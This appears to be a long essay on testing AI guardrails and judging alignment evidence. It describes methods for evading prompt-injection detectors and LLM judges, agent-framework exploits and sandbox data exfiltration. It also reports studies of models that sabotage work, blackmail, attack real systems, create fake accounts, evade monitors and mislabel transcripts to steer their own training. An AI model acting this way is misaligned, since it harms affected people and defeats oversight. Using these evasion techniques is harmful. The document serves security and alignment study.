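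To find out why, they lowered the threshold to 0.6 and sent the same prompt again, and the software then blocked it. The judge was therefore still returning a score, but the attacker could influence it. A lower threshold would not fix this, because an attacker who can move the score to 0.675 can probably move it further.

Their second demonstration used a web page containing a hidden instruction to send out a secret that the user had given the agent. The prompt-injection check blocked the plain version of the page but allowed a version that also included text addressed to the judge, and the agent tried to send the secret.

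The missing test was an attack written to fool both the judge and the protected model at once. OpenAI had reason to expect such an attack, because its 2023 guide for developers warned that language models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself" (quoted in Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails*, 2025).

McCauley and Schulz conclude that using a language model to detect prompt injections is "fundamentally flawed", because a judge will be vulnerable whenever the model it protects is. Their demonstrations support only the narrower claim that one input can fool both. They report no success rates and tested one small model as the judge. Each demonstration also appears to have used a single check, although OpenAI's documentation recommends a separate moderation check for openly harmful requests. The moderation check might have caught the biological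 request, or missed it because the request was disguised. The software blocked both of the original attacks, so it would have stopped somebody who merely copied them.

### Six detectors before and after evasion

McCauley and Schulz recommend independent checks, but when a detector differs from the model it protects, the model may understand text that the detector cannot. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors, most of them small classifiers trained to detect attacks. They first measured how many published attack prompts each detector caught. They then altered the prompts with twelve character-level changes, such as using lookalike letters or hiding the text in invisible characters, and with eight programs that swap or misspell influential words.

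The table shows the share of attack prompts that each detector missed. The figures for altered prompts are averages over the techniques.

| Detector | Injections, unaltered | Characters altered | Words altered | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Characters altered | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 73% | 13% |
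| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 36% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 1% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | – | – | – |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 13% | 73% | 65% |

Meta's and Vijil's detectors were almost perfect on the unaltered prompts but missed most of those with altered characters. A buyer who saw only the first result would not have known about this weakness. The makers could have found it by altering their own test prompts and rerunning them. Researchers had described attacks of this kind by 2021.

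The rates after evasion can also mislead readers who don't compare them with the rates before. Azure's detector missed 13% of jailbreaks with altered words, which Hackett and colleagues count as successful attacks. But it had already missed eight of the 78 unaltered jailbreaks, and the alterations raised that to about ten. The comparison is rougher for injections, because the percentages for unaltered injections appear to be out of 650 prompts, while the alterations were tested on 476.

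"Success" here means only that the detector labelled an attack as harmless, not that a model then obeyed it. Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked, but they call for more rigorous measurements. They report detection rates only for attack prompts, so the figures leave out over-refusal.

The researchers, from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, told the makers about these techniques between February 2024 and April 2025, and all the makers agreed to publication. Protect AI released the second version of its guardrail in April 2024, though the disclosures may not have prompted the changes. This version missed far fewer injections with altered characters than the first, but it still missed two thirds of those with altered words.

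### One email to Copilot

A working product usually has several defences, and an attacker has to get past all of them. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot could leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything.

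Aim got the email past a model-based classifier that looks for injected instructions, then got the data past ordinary software that restricts links, images and the sites a browser may contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

Testing the classifier alone could have revealed only the first of these weaknesses. The missing test was an attempt to extract data from the whole system, with every defence switched on and an attacker who could try to bypass each in turn.

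### Attacks that skip the model

An agent framework sends the conversation to a model, the model names a tool and what to do with it, and the framework runs the tool. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber presented CoreBreak, a set of flaws in three frameworks that let an attacker run a tool that no model had called. System prompts, content filters and refusal training were irrelevant because the attack did not involve the model.

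*CoreBreak*, from trackr.live, explains that the three flaws differed in what an attacker needed before exploiting them. The severity scores are on a standard scale that goes up to 10.

| Framework | What the attacker needed | Severity | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | Permission to send requests to the agent | 8.6 | By 31 July |
| Google Agent Development Kit | A way to insert events into the agent's session history | 9.3 | 16 July |
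| Vercel AI SDK | Untrusted code already running in the agent's sandbox | 6.3 | 10 July |

The flaw in Google's software affected human approval, which many builders rely on for risky actions. The software accepted an approval without checking that it matched the tool and the details the model had proposed. Before the fix, if the CV-screening system's log showed a recruiter approving an interview invitation, no one could tell from the log alone whether the system then sent that invitation.

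Amazon's cloud division, AWS, thanked the researchers and changed its managed service to reject the forged requests. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) also says that an attacker could use only the tools that a customer had given the agent. But AWS did not make the same change for customers who build their own agents on its open-source toolkit, Strands. The Strands documentation says that the agent trusts its message history, so customers have to check whatever they put into it. Trackr.live notes that the feature behind the flaw is a legitimate way to resume interrupted work and becomes dangerous only when a stranger's text reaches the history. Customers need to know which product they have, because AWS fixed this behaviour as a flaw in the managed service but documents it as a feature of Strands.

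A builder could have run a million jailbreaks against the models in these frameworks without finding CoreBreak. The missing test is much simpler. It sends a harmless forged request and checks that the software rejects it. AWS's fix came without a version number that customers could record, so trackr.live suggests that they repeat such a test every quarter and keep the results.

It also suggests searching an agent's logs for tools that ran without an earlier request from a model, but warns that a search for names the logs don't use will find nothing even if there were attacks. The builder should first test the search on a log that is known to contain a tool call. There is no public record of anyone using CoreBreak outside research, but this is limited reassurance because standard logs may omit the message contents that would reveal an attack.

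Similar bugs turned up elsewhere that summer. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July. One of them, at Manifold Security, found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, waited for the user to click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but never checked that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had told Claude to act without asking. The check was missing from the extension's code, so improving Claude's judgement would not have fixed the flaw.

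Ordinary code is usually easier to test than a model because it handles the same input the same way every time, but engineers can still repair it badly. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) disclosed a flaw in how AgentCore's toolkit installs packages. The code checked each package name against an incomplete list of forbidden patterns. Five weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) disclosed another flaw of the same type in the same function. Testing that the code rejected inputs that exploited the first flaw would not have revealed the second. Reviewers would have had to ask which package names the function should accept and whether it could accept any others. CaMeL's interpreter and policies need the same kind of scrutiny.

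### How far one hijacked agent can reach

Some cases combine a fooled model with an ordinary security mistake. In October 2026, the company Zenity published an attack on AgentCore that began with a chat message to a single public agent. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the message got the agent to reveal its AWS credentials. These gave access to all AgentCore agents in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memories and stored passwords for other services.

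In Cornelißen's view, only the first step was new, and cloud engineers had known the rest of the pattern for years. The default permissions were too broad. In July, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had reported a comparable problem in Google's agent platform, where one compromised agent could take over all the others in a project.

A builder can look for this weakness by assuming that an attacker already controls one agent, giving a tester that agent's credentials, and listing everything the tester can reach. This doesn't require fooling a model, and the result doesn't depend on how likely a jailbreak is. For the CV-screening system, it would show whether a hijacked agent could read only the current application or all of the company's files.

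AWS had made the first step of the attack harder by February. According to Zenity, AWS also narrowed the default permissions between June and the end of September. AWS does not think the attack exploits a vulnerability. The disagreement is partly about what AWS had promised, since its documentation makes customers responsible for deciding who may call an agent and checking what callers send.

A company can also respond to a bypass by changing its claim. AWS revised its documentation after researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that data could leave AgentCore's sandbox. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that AWS used to describe the sandbox as completely cut off from the network and now says it has limited access. The new description is more accurate, but anyone who had cited the old one as evidence that their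 own system could not leak data now needs other evidence.

### Do the layers fail separately?

Makers often respond to reports like these by saying that a guardrail is only one layer of protection. This is a reasonable defence, and many of the critics agree with it. McCauley and Schulz recommend using model-based checks as "a supplement, but not a substitute" for other protection. But a layer helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the others miss.

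Hackett and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They tested five detectors on injections with altered characters. If the detectors failed independently, the chance that such a prompt would get past all five would be the product of their miss rates:

0.72 × 0.77 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.88 ≈ 7%

But one of the twelve techniques, which hides the text in invisible characters, got every prompt past every detector. If attackers used all twelve equally often, this one alone would let through 1/12 of the prompts, or about 8%, and the others would add to that. An attacker who knows this one works can use it every time and get past all five detectors. A few lines of code that remove invisible characters would probably do more against this technique than a sixth detector of the same kind.

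Products from different companies can also share subtler weaknesses. Azure's detector does not reveal its confidence scores, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell which words to change. Hackett and colleagues therefore used the scores from Protect AI's second version to choose the words, then tried the altered prompts on Azure's detector. For injections, seven of the eight programs became more successful. One program's success rate against Azure rose from 63% to 72%. The gain is modest, but it means that an attacker can use a public detector to improve attacks on one that hides its scores.

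CoreBreak made several layers fail for a different reason. A system prompt, a content filter and a model's training to refuse act only when the software calls the model, so a request that avoids the model avoids all three, even though each may have different blind spots. The restriction on which tools the agent has does not depend on the model, and it still limited the damage.

Even when layers have unrelated weaknesses, multiplying their failure rates overstates how well they protect against a patient attacker. Suppose two filters each stop 99% of random attacks, independently. Together they let through one in 10,000. But an attacker who can see which filter blocked an attempt can work on them one at a time. If each takes ten hours to beat, beating both may take about 20 hours rather than 1,000. It may take longer because the same text has to get past both filters, but measuring how much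 longer requires testing them together. EchoLeak's discoverers found a way past each of a series of layers.

To measure how the layers overlap, a builder should run every layer on every test attack, even after another layer has blocked it. Most systems stop at the first block, so their records don't show whether the next layer would also have caught the attack. The test should also include attacks designed against the whole stack, because layers that miss different attacks from an old collection may still miss the same new one.

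### What reaches the public record

Researchers who fail to break a product rarely publish the failure, so the number of published bypasses depends on how many people tried as well as on how weak the product is. Suppose that 200 researchers attack a popular guardrail and 2% succeed, while ten attack an obscure one and 30% succeed. If every success is published, the popular guardrail will have four published bypasses and the obscure one three, although attacks on the obscure one succeed 15 times as often. A product with no published bypasses may be strong, or nobody may have tried to break it.

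Many of those who publish bypasses are security companies with something to sell, including HiddenLayer, Mindgard, Aim, Manifold and Zenity. Their commercial interests don't make a successful demonstration false, and readers can check some of the demonstrations. For example, OpenAI's Guardrails code is public, including the judge's instructions. Commercial interests matter more for which products a company attacks, how broadly it states its conclusions and which remedy it recommends.

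Redpanda's *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent* (2026) recommends a remedy that goes well beyond its evidence. Redpanda sells software that checks each tool call against written rules and that the agent cannot alter. In 3,621 trials with four models, Redpanda reports that agents whose only guardrails were rules in their prompts leaked protected data or took forbidden actions 57.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for agents using its product.

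That is a large difference, but the trials used prompt injection, not the forged requests that made CoreBreak possible. Redpanda acknowledges this and calls prompt injection a "sibling attack class". The company also compared its product with a reviewer model. In trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reviewer failed 58.6% of the time and the product 0.0%. But the reviewer read the agent's answer only after the tools had run, too late to stop a forbidden action. The result is good evidence that a check should come before the action, but much weaker evidence that the check should not be a model. A fairer baseline would be a reviewer model that examines each tool call before it runs, as OpenAI's prompt-injection check does.

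Reports from people with nothing to sell are therefore useful, though they may have other biases. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, described an attack in which instructions planted in a trusted software library made an agent run an attacker's commands despite its existing safeguards. The institute concludes that such agents are unfit for safety-critical uses. Its finding agrees with the vendors', which makes it less likely that the reported weaknesses are merely a sales pitch, but one more successful attack doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

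A single bypass refutes the claim that a product stops every attack, but it barely affects the claim that the product reduces risk, which was all that some makers had claimed. Okta's *Phishing the agent* reports both refusals and a leak in one set of experiments. Agents built on Claude often noticed suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed its credentials. Another agent, asked for a screenshot, sent one that showed a secret access token. The refusals are evidence that the safeguards had some effect, even though they failed to protect that token.

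Measuring how much a product reduces risk requires counting the attacks it stopped. Malwarebytes mentions a comparison by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team in which one of three AI platforms blocked barely half of the jailbreak attempts and the other two did better. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws could produce similar figures for their own products by publishing the number of failed attempts alongside the successful ones.

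## Whether good behaviour in tests shows good aims

When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, it published a report on their safety tests. A critic on an alignment research forum asked how the report would have differed if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well until its release would have produced much the same results. The critic also suspected that Anthropic had used the tests to guide training and then released a version that passed. If so, any released version would have passed, whatever its aims.

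Some of the report's authors replied that they had not trained the model against a fixed set of tests in this way, and that their aim had been to find problems, not to prove the model safe. They had also tested early versions, and thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage. One of them doubted that the model was capable of such a pretence, at least without sometimes planning it in its written reasoning.

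That last reason concerns the model's abilities, not its aims, so developers have to check it again for every new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still begins its case against dangerous misalignment with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Claims about behaviour and robustness are easier to test than claims about aims. Testing a fragile filter doesn't make it stronger, but a system with the wrong aims may behave better only while it is being tested.

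### What a pass is worth

Suppose an aligned system passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a misaligned system passes it 95% of the time because it usually recognises tests. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who gave the system a 50% chance of being aligned before the test should give it about 51% after it passes.

Running more tests may not help much. If the results of 100 such tests were independent, an aligned system would pass them all 37% of the time and a misaligned one 0.6% of the time, a ratio of about 62. But related tests rarely give independent results. A system that recognises one test by its unconvincing emails will probably recognise the other 99 if the same people wrote all 100.

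A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The misaligned system fails five times as often as the aligned one (5% against 1%), so a single failure lowers a 50% probability that a system is aligned to 17%. Tests are also more informative when they are harder to recognise. If the misaligned system passed only half the time, one pass would raise the probability from 50% to 66%, about as much as 17 independent passes on the original test.

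### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own audits, a judge model examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and classified 43% of transcripts as ones where this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models.

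cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The arithmetic above depends on exactly that. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same anyway would pose no problem for testers.

One way to measure the effect is to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test and run the test again. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that doing this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Interfering with a model's internals may have other effects, but the original 0% was clearly an incomplete measure of the model's willingness to blackmail.

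Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model mentioned earlier, secretly changed its assigned work in a fictional AI project in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the runs it wrote that it might be in a test, and it sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and four of the other eight. The numbers are small, but sabotage was no less common in the runs where the model had raised the possibility of a test.

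### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also produce good test results without intending to deceive anyone, by training the model on cases that resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far the resulting improvement extends. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

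Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, with responses in which the assistant behaved well. Its average misbehaviour rate on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

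They then tried training data that was quite unlike the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the assistant faces no dilemma and takes no action. This data reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as the set of similar dilemmas, which had 28 times as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. An improvement on a test is therefore better evidence about aims when the training did not resemble the test.

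Sonnet 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it rose when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Both findings suggest that its low blackmail rate was partly specific to that kind of test.

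Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often on a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then falls back on what it learned about AI characters from its original training text, which includes much science fiction. They also trace much of the misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Adding tool definitions to the training conversations helped substantially, even when the tools were useless for the user's request. Scaffold builders routinely give a model a new name and tools, so they may be moving it away from the conditions in which its developer made it behave well.

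### When the prompt is wrong about the world

Tests of aims usually depend on a description of the situation, which the model may not believe. The description can also be unintentionally false. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

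In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside computers installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of these computers leaked login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database. The model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that the models' statements did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from real systems after only 1% of its actions.

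The researchers also replayed the incident with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Telling the model outright that the target was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model's stated belief that nothing was real therefore explains rather little of what it did.

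Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers paused the replay and asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had.

A separate incident shows that the false prompt was not the only cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

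In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states in its reasoning that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that permits itself anything in a simulation could do real harm if it mistook a real situation for a simulated one.

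Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulated version of these tests. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Comparing old and new models with their test awareness suppressed might help decide between these explanations.

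The builder of the CV-screening system could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the builder writes in the system prompt that all outgoing email goes to a test server, and nobody deletes the line when the system goes live. If the agent is careless with email it takes to be a test, it will then be careless with real rejection letters.

### What instructions change

Most scaffold builders cannot retrain the model, so they rely on instructions. These can make a large difference even when there is no attacker. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to interact with the real company's system 69% of the time. This fell to 23% with a notice on the system that prohibited access, and nearly all of those interactions were read-only. It fell to zero with a forceful note in the user's message.

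How long an instruction keeps working is another matter. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 replays that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The original run lasted for nearly 1,900 actions. A builder who tests an instruction by placing it just before the decision may greatly overestimate how well it would work at the start of a long task. The reminder was a user message. A system prompt might remain effective for longer, but the builder would have to test that. Code in the scaffold could also repeat the instruction at every step.

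Instructions can also change the form of misbehaviour. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions, such as an instruction to help maintain a surveillance system. The judge had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant" with those instructions, and the right label was always "non-compliant". The prompt added that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the label "compliant" instead, the rate fell to 16.7%.

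This is a good design for studying aims, because the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same and only the consequence changed. The model was evidently using its labels to influence training. (The researchers had picked transcripts that Claude models were likely to care about, so the rates say little about ordinary judging.)

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut wrong labels to 6.7% of the 90 calls, but the model gave no usable label in 68 of them, mostly because it refused to. Of the 22 labels that a builder could have used, six were wrong, which is more than a quarter. Refusing openly is much better than lying, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right label 92% of the time under the same definition. Still, anyone who uses a model as a critic should count its refusals and check whether its verdicts change when their apparent consequences do.

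Some builders try to change a model's outlook instead of forbidding particular acts. The forum post *I tested whether relational ethics reduces instrumental convergence* describes a system prompt that asks a model to respond out of care for everyone involved, and tests it on 76 scenarios that tempt models to deceive people, avoid shutdown or pursue other such means to a goal. Across 24 models, the rate of such behaviour fell from 36.4% to 27.9%, although shutdown evasion barely changed and a few models got worse. The author writes, "I haven't changed what the models are", and the post reports no comparison with an ordinary safety instruction.

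### Looking in unfamiliar places

Better evidence about aims has to come from behaviour that a misaligned system would be less likely to show than an aligned one. One source is tests of situations unlike any in the model's training or the builder's earlier tests. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules.

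Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The alignment tests had given little indication of how much the exercises mattered. On a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores better, a version trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

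Long runs can reveal changes that short ones miss. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. When researchers paused Mythos 5's run soon after it had decided to publish the package and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it acknowledged this in almost none. A tester who questioned the model only near the start would have greatly overestimated how candid it would be later.

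Testers should also repeat runs, because a single good act can be luck rather than evidence of good aims. Another Claude model, used only for research inside Anthropic, broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In a different replay, researchers told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. This more encouraging result suggests that some of the recklessness came from having no permitted way to stop, which a scaffold can easily provide.

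### Reading the model's reasoning and internal states

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is often the most useful evidence of why it acted. Anthropic trusts this reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the incidents also showed weaknesses in both. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not see.

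Written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. One of Anthropic's model-based monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. In the case of the internal research model, however, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Builders should therefore test a monitor with and without access to the reasoning.

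Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems without showing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. This weakens the argument that a deceptive model would have to write down its plans. Monitors that see only actions are not an easy substitute. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off such a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (The figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.)

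Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that does not depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into an English description. In 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation. In 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

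The tool's descriptions may reflect doubts that the model did not express, but the tool can invent things, and Anthropic calls the evidence weak. To turn the 19% into a likelihood ratio, researchers would need to know how often the tool produces such descriptions when a model has no doubts. They could test it on models deliberately trained to have a hidden aim and on models without one, and count its mistakes. Until then, internal evidence is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for certifying that a system is aligned.

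### Is reliable behaviour enough?

A builder may reply that, for the systems people use now, "aligned" need only mean that a system behaves reliably, and that customers don't need claims about its aims. AISI uses the word for whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". That is easier to test than Christiano's intent alignment, and it avoids hard questions about whether a language model has aims at all. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

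The reply is good for the simplest version of the CV-screening system, which has no tools. Each run is short, and a recruiter reads the result. The builder can sample the situations the system will meet, measure how often it goes wrong, and limit what it can do. If it behaves well under those conditions, its owner has little practical need to know why.

The reply is weaker for an agent that works for hours with broad access, because "reliably" then has to cover situations that no test has sampled. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 did not show misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Anyone who wanted to predict what Mythos 5 would do in a new situation needed to know the cause, whether it was an aim, a habit or a flaw in its reasoning. Calling alignment a matter of behaviour doesn't remove that need. A builder who has tested a system only on ordinary CVs can tell a customer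 that it behaves well on ordinary CVs, which is more useful than saying it is aligned.

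## Combining the evidence into a case that others can check

Anyone who relies on a claim about a system, or wants to dispute it, needs to see how the tests support it. Engineers set this out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. It starts with one main claim, breaks it into narrower claims that should together establish it, and gives evidence for each. The case should also list untested assumptions and any evidence against the main claim.

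*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars adopted it later. The people who know the system have to explain why it is safe where they intend to use it, instead of following a fixed list of rules.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to catastrophic risks from AI. The developer first describes the whole system, including the people who run it, and lists the outcomes it must avoid. The developer then divides the system into subsystems, such as an agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs, and argues that no subsystem is likely to cause such an outcome alone. Finally, the developer addresses harm that could arise from interactions between subsystems. The argument holds only for a stated period, after which the developer has to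 make it again.

Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument, including that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe and that it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. Scaffolds make the first kind harder to support because, as they concede, a developer's testers probably won't find the best scaffold for a dangerous task. Somebody who later builds a better one could make the model capable of things its developer had ruled out.

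### A case for an email assistant

Suppose a company's sales staff use an assistant that summarises incoming email, looks up customer records and drafts replies. A system prompt forbids it to reveal one customer's data to another. An input filter checks incoming emails for injected instructions, and a critic checks each draft. Nothing goes out until an employee clicks "send". (All the figures in this example are invented.)

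For others to check a builder's claim that an assistant is safe, the claim must be specific, for example: "From January to June, while the sales staff use version 3.2 to answer email, there is less than a 5% chance that an attacker obtains another customer's data through it. We expect at most 40 attacks. Attackers can put any text in an email but cannot see unsent drafts."

| Claim under it | Evidence | Weakest point |
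|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot send anything without a click | Review of the code, and forged requests that the software rejected | A route to the mail server that the reviewers overlooked |
| Attackers rarely get another customer's data into a draft | 60 distinct attacks by paid outsiders who had the code, of which 3 worked | Real attackers may be better than the testers |
| Employees usually notice such a draft | A trial with 120 planted drafts, of which staff sent 30 | Staff in a trial may be more alert than usual |
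| Staff leave the filter and critic switched on | 1,000 harmless emails, of which the system blocked 20 | Busy staff may put up with less |

The third and fourth rows depend on people, who are also part of the system. The security case includes over-refusal because staff who lose too many harmless emails will look for a way around the filter.

Each row looks respectable by itself. But 3 attacks in 60 is 5%, and staff sent a quarter of the bad drafts, so about 1.25% of attacks should succeed. Over 40 attacks, the chance of at least one leak is

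1 − (1 − 0.0125)⁴⁰ ≈ 40%

The builder's evidence therefore contradicts the top claim, which requires a success rate of at most about 0.13% per attack. Only 60 attacks were tried, so the rate of getting data into a draft could plausibly be 12%, which would raise the chance of a leak to about 70%. The calculation also assumes that employees notice an attacker's draft as often as a planted one, but an attacker can try to make the draft look routine. If employees never noticed attackers' drafts, the chance of a leak would be 87%.

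More testing would only measure this weakness more precisely. The builder could instead change the scaffold's code so that the assistant sees only the current conversation and the record that matches the sender's address. The model would then have no other customer's data to reveal, however an email manipulates it, unless somebody had pasted that data into the conversation. The case would then depend mostly on code that reviewers can check, and on the assumption that the sender really is the customer. Someone who takes over a customer's email account could still get that customer's record. The assistant would also be less useful because it could no longer answer questions that need several records.

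The case needs a separate claim about behaviour to cover accidental leaks. If 3,000 new test emails produced no bad drafts, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or 100 bad drafts in 100,000 replies. The restriction on records would also help prevent accidental leaks.

The case includes no baseline or ablation because the top claim doesn't attribute the assistant's security to any particular component. The builder will need both before advertising the critic as the reason the assistant is secure, and will need an ablation before removing the critic. The case also has to name the exact configuration, since the results no longer apply if it changes. It has to describe the attackers' knowledge and effort in enough detail for readers to judge the 60 attacks.

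### What is missing for a claim about aims

The email assistant's builder doesn't need a claim about the model's aims, because the model has access to so little. The builder of an agent with wide access may need one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, drafted the argument that such a claim would require.

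One safety case based on debate concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and the developers then reset the data centre. Debate is used to train the model, not as a scaffold in which finished models argue. One copy of the model supports its answer with smaller claims, a second copy estimates how probable each claim is, and people settle only a small part of the dispute. The aim is to find rules under which honesty earns the most reward.

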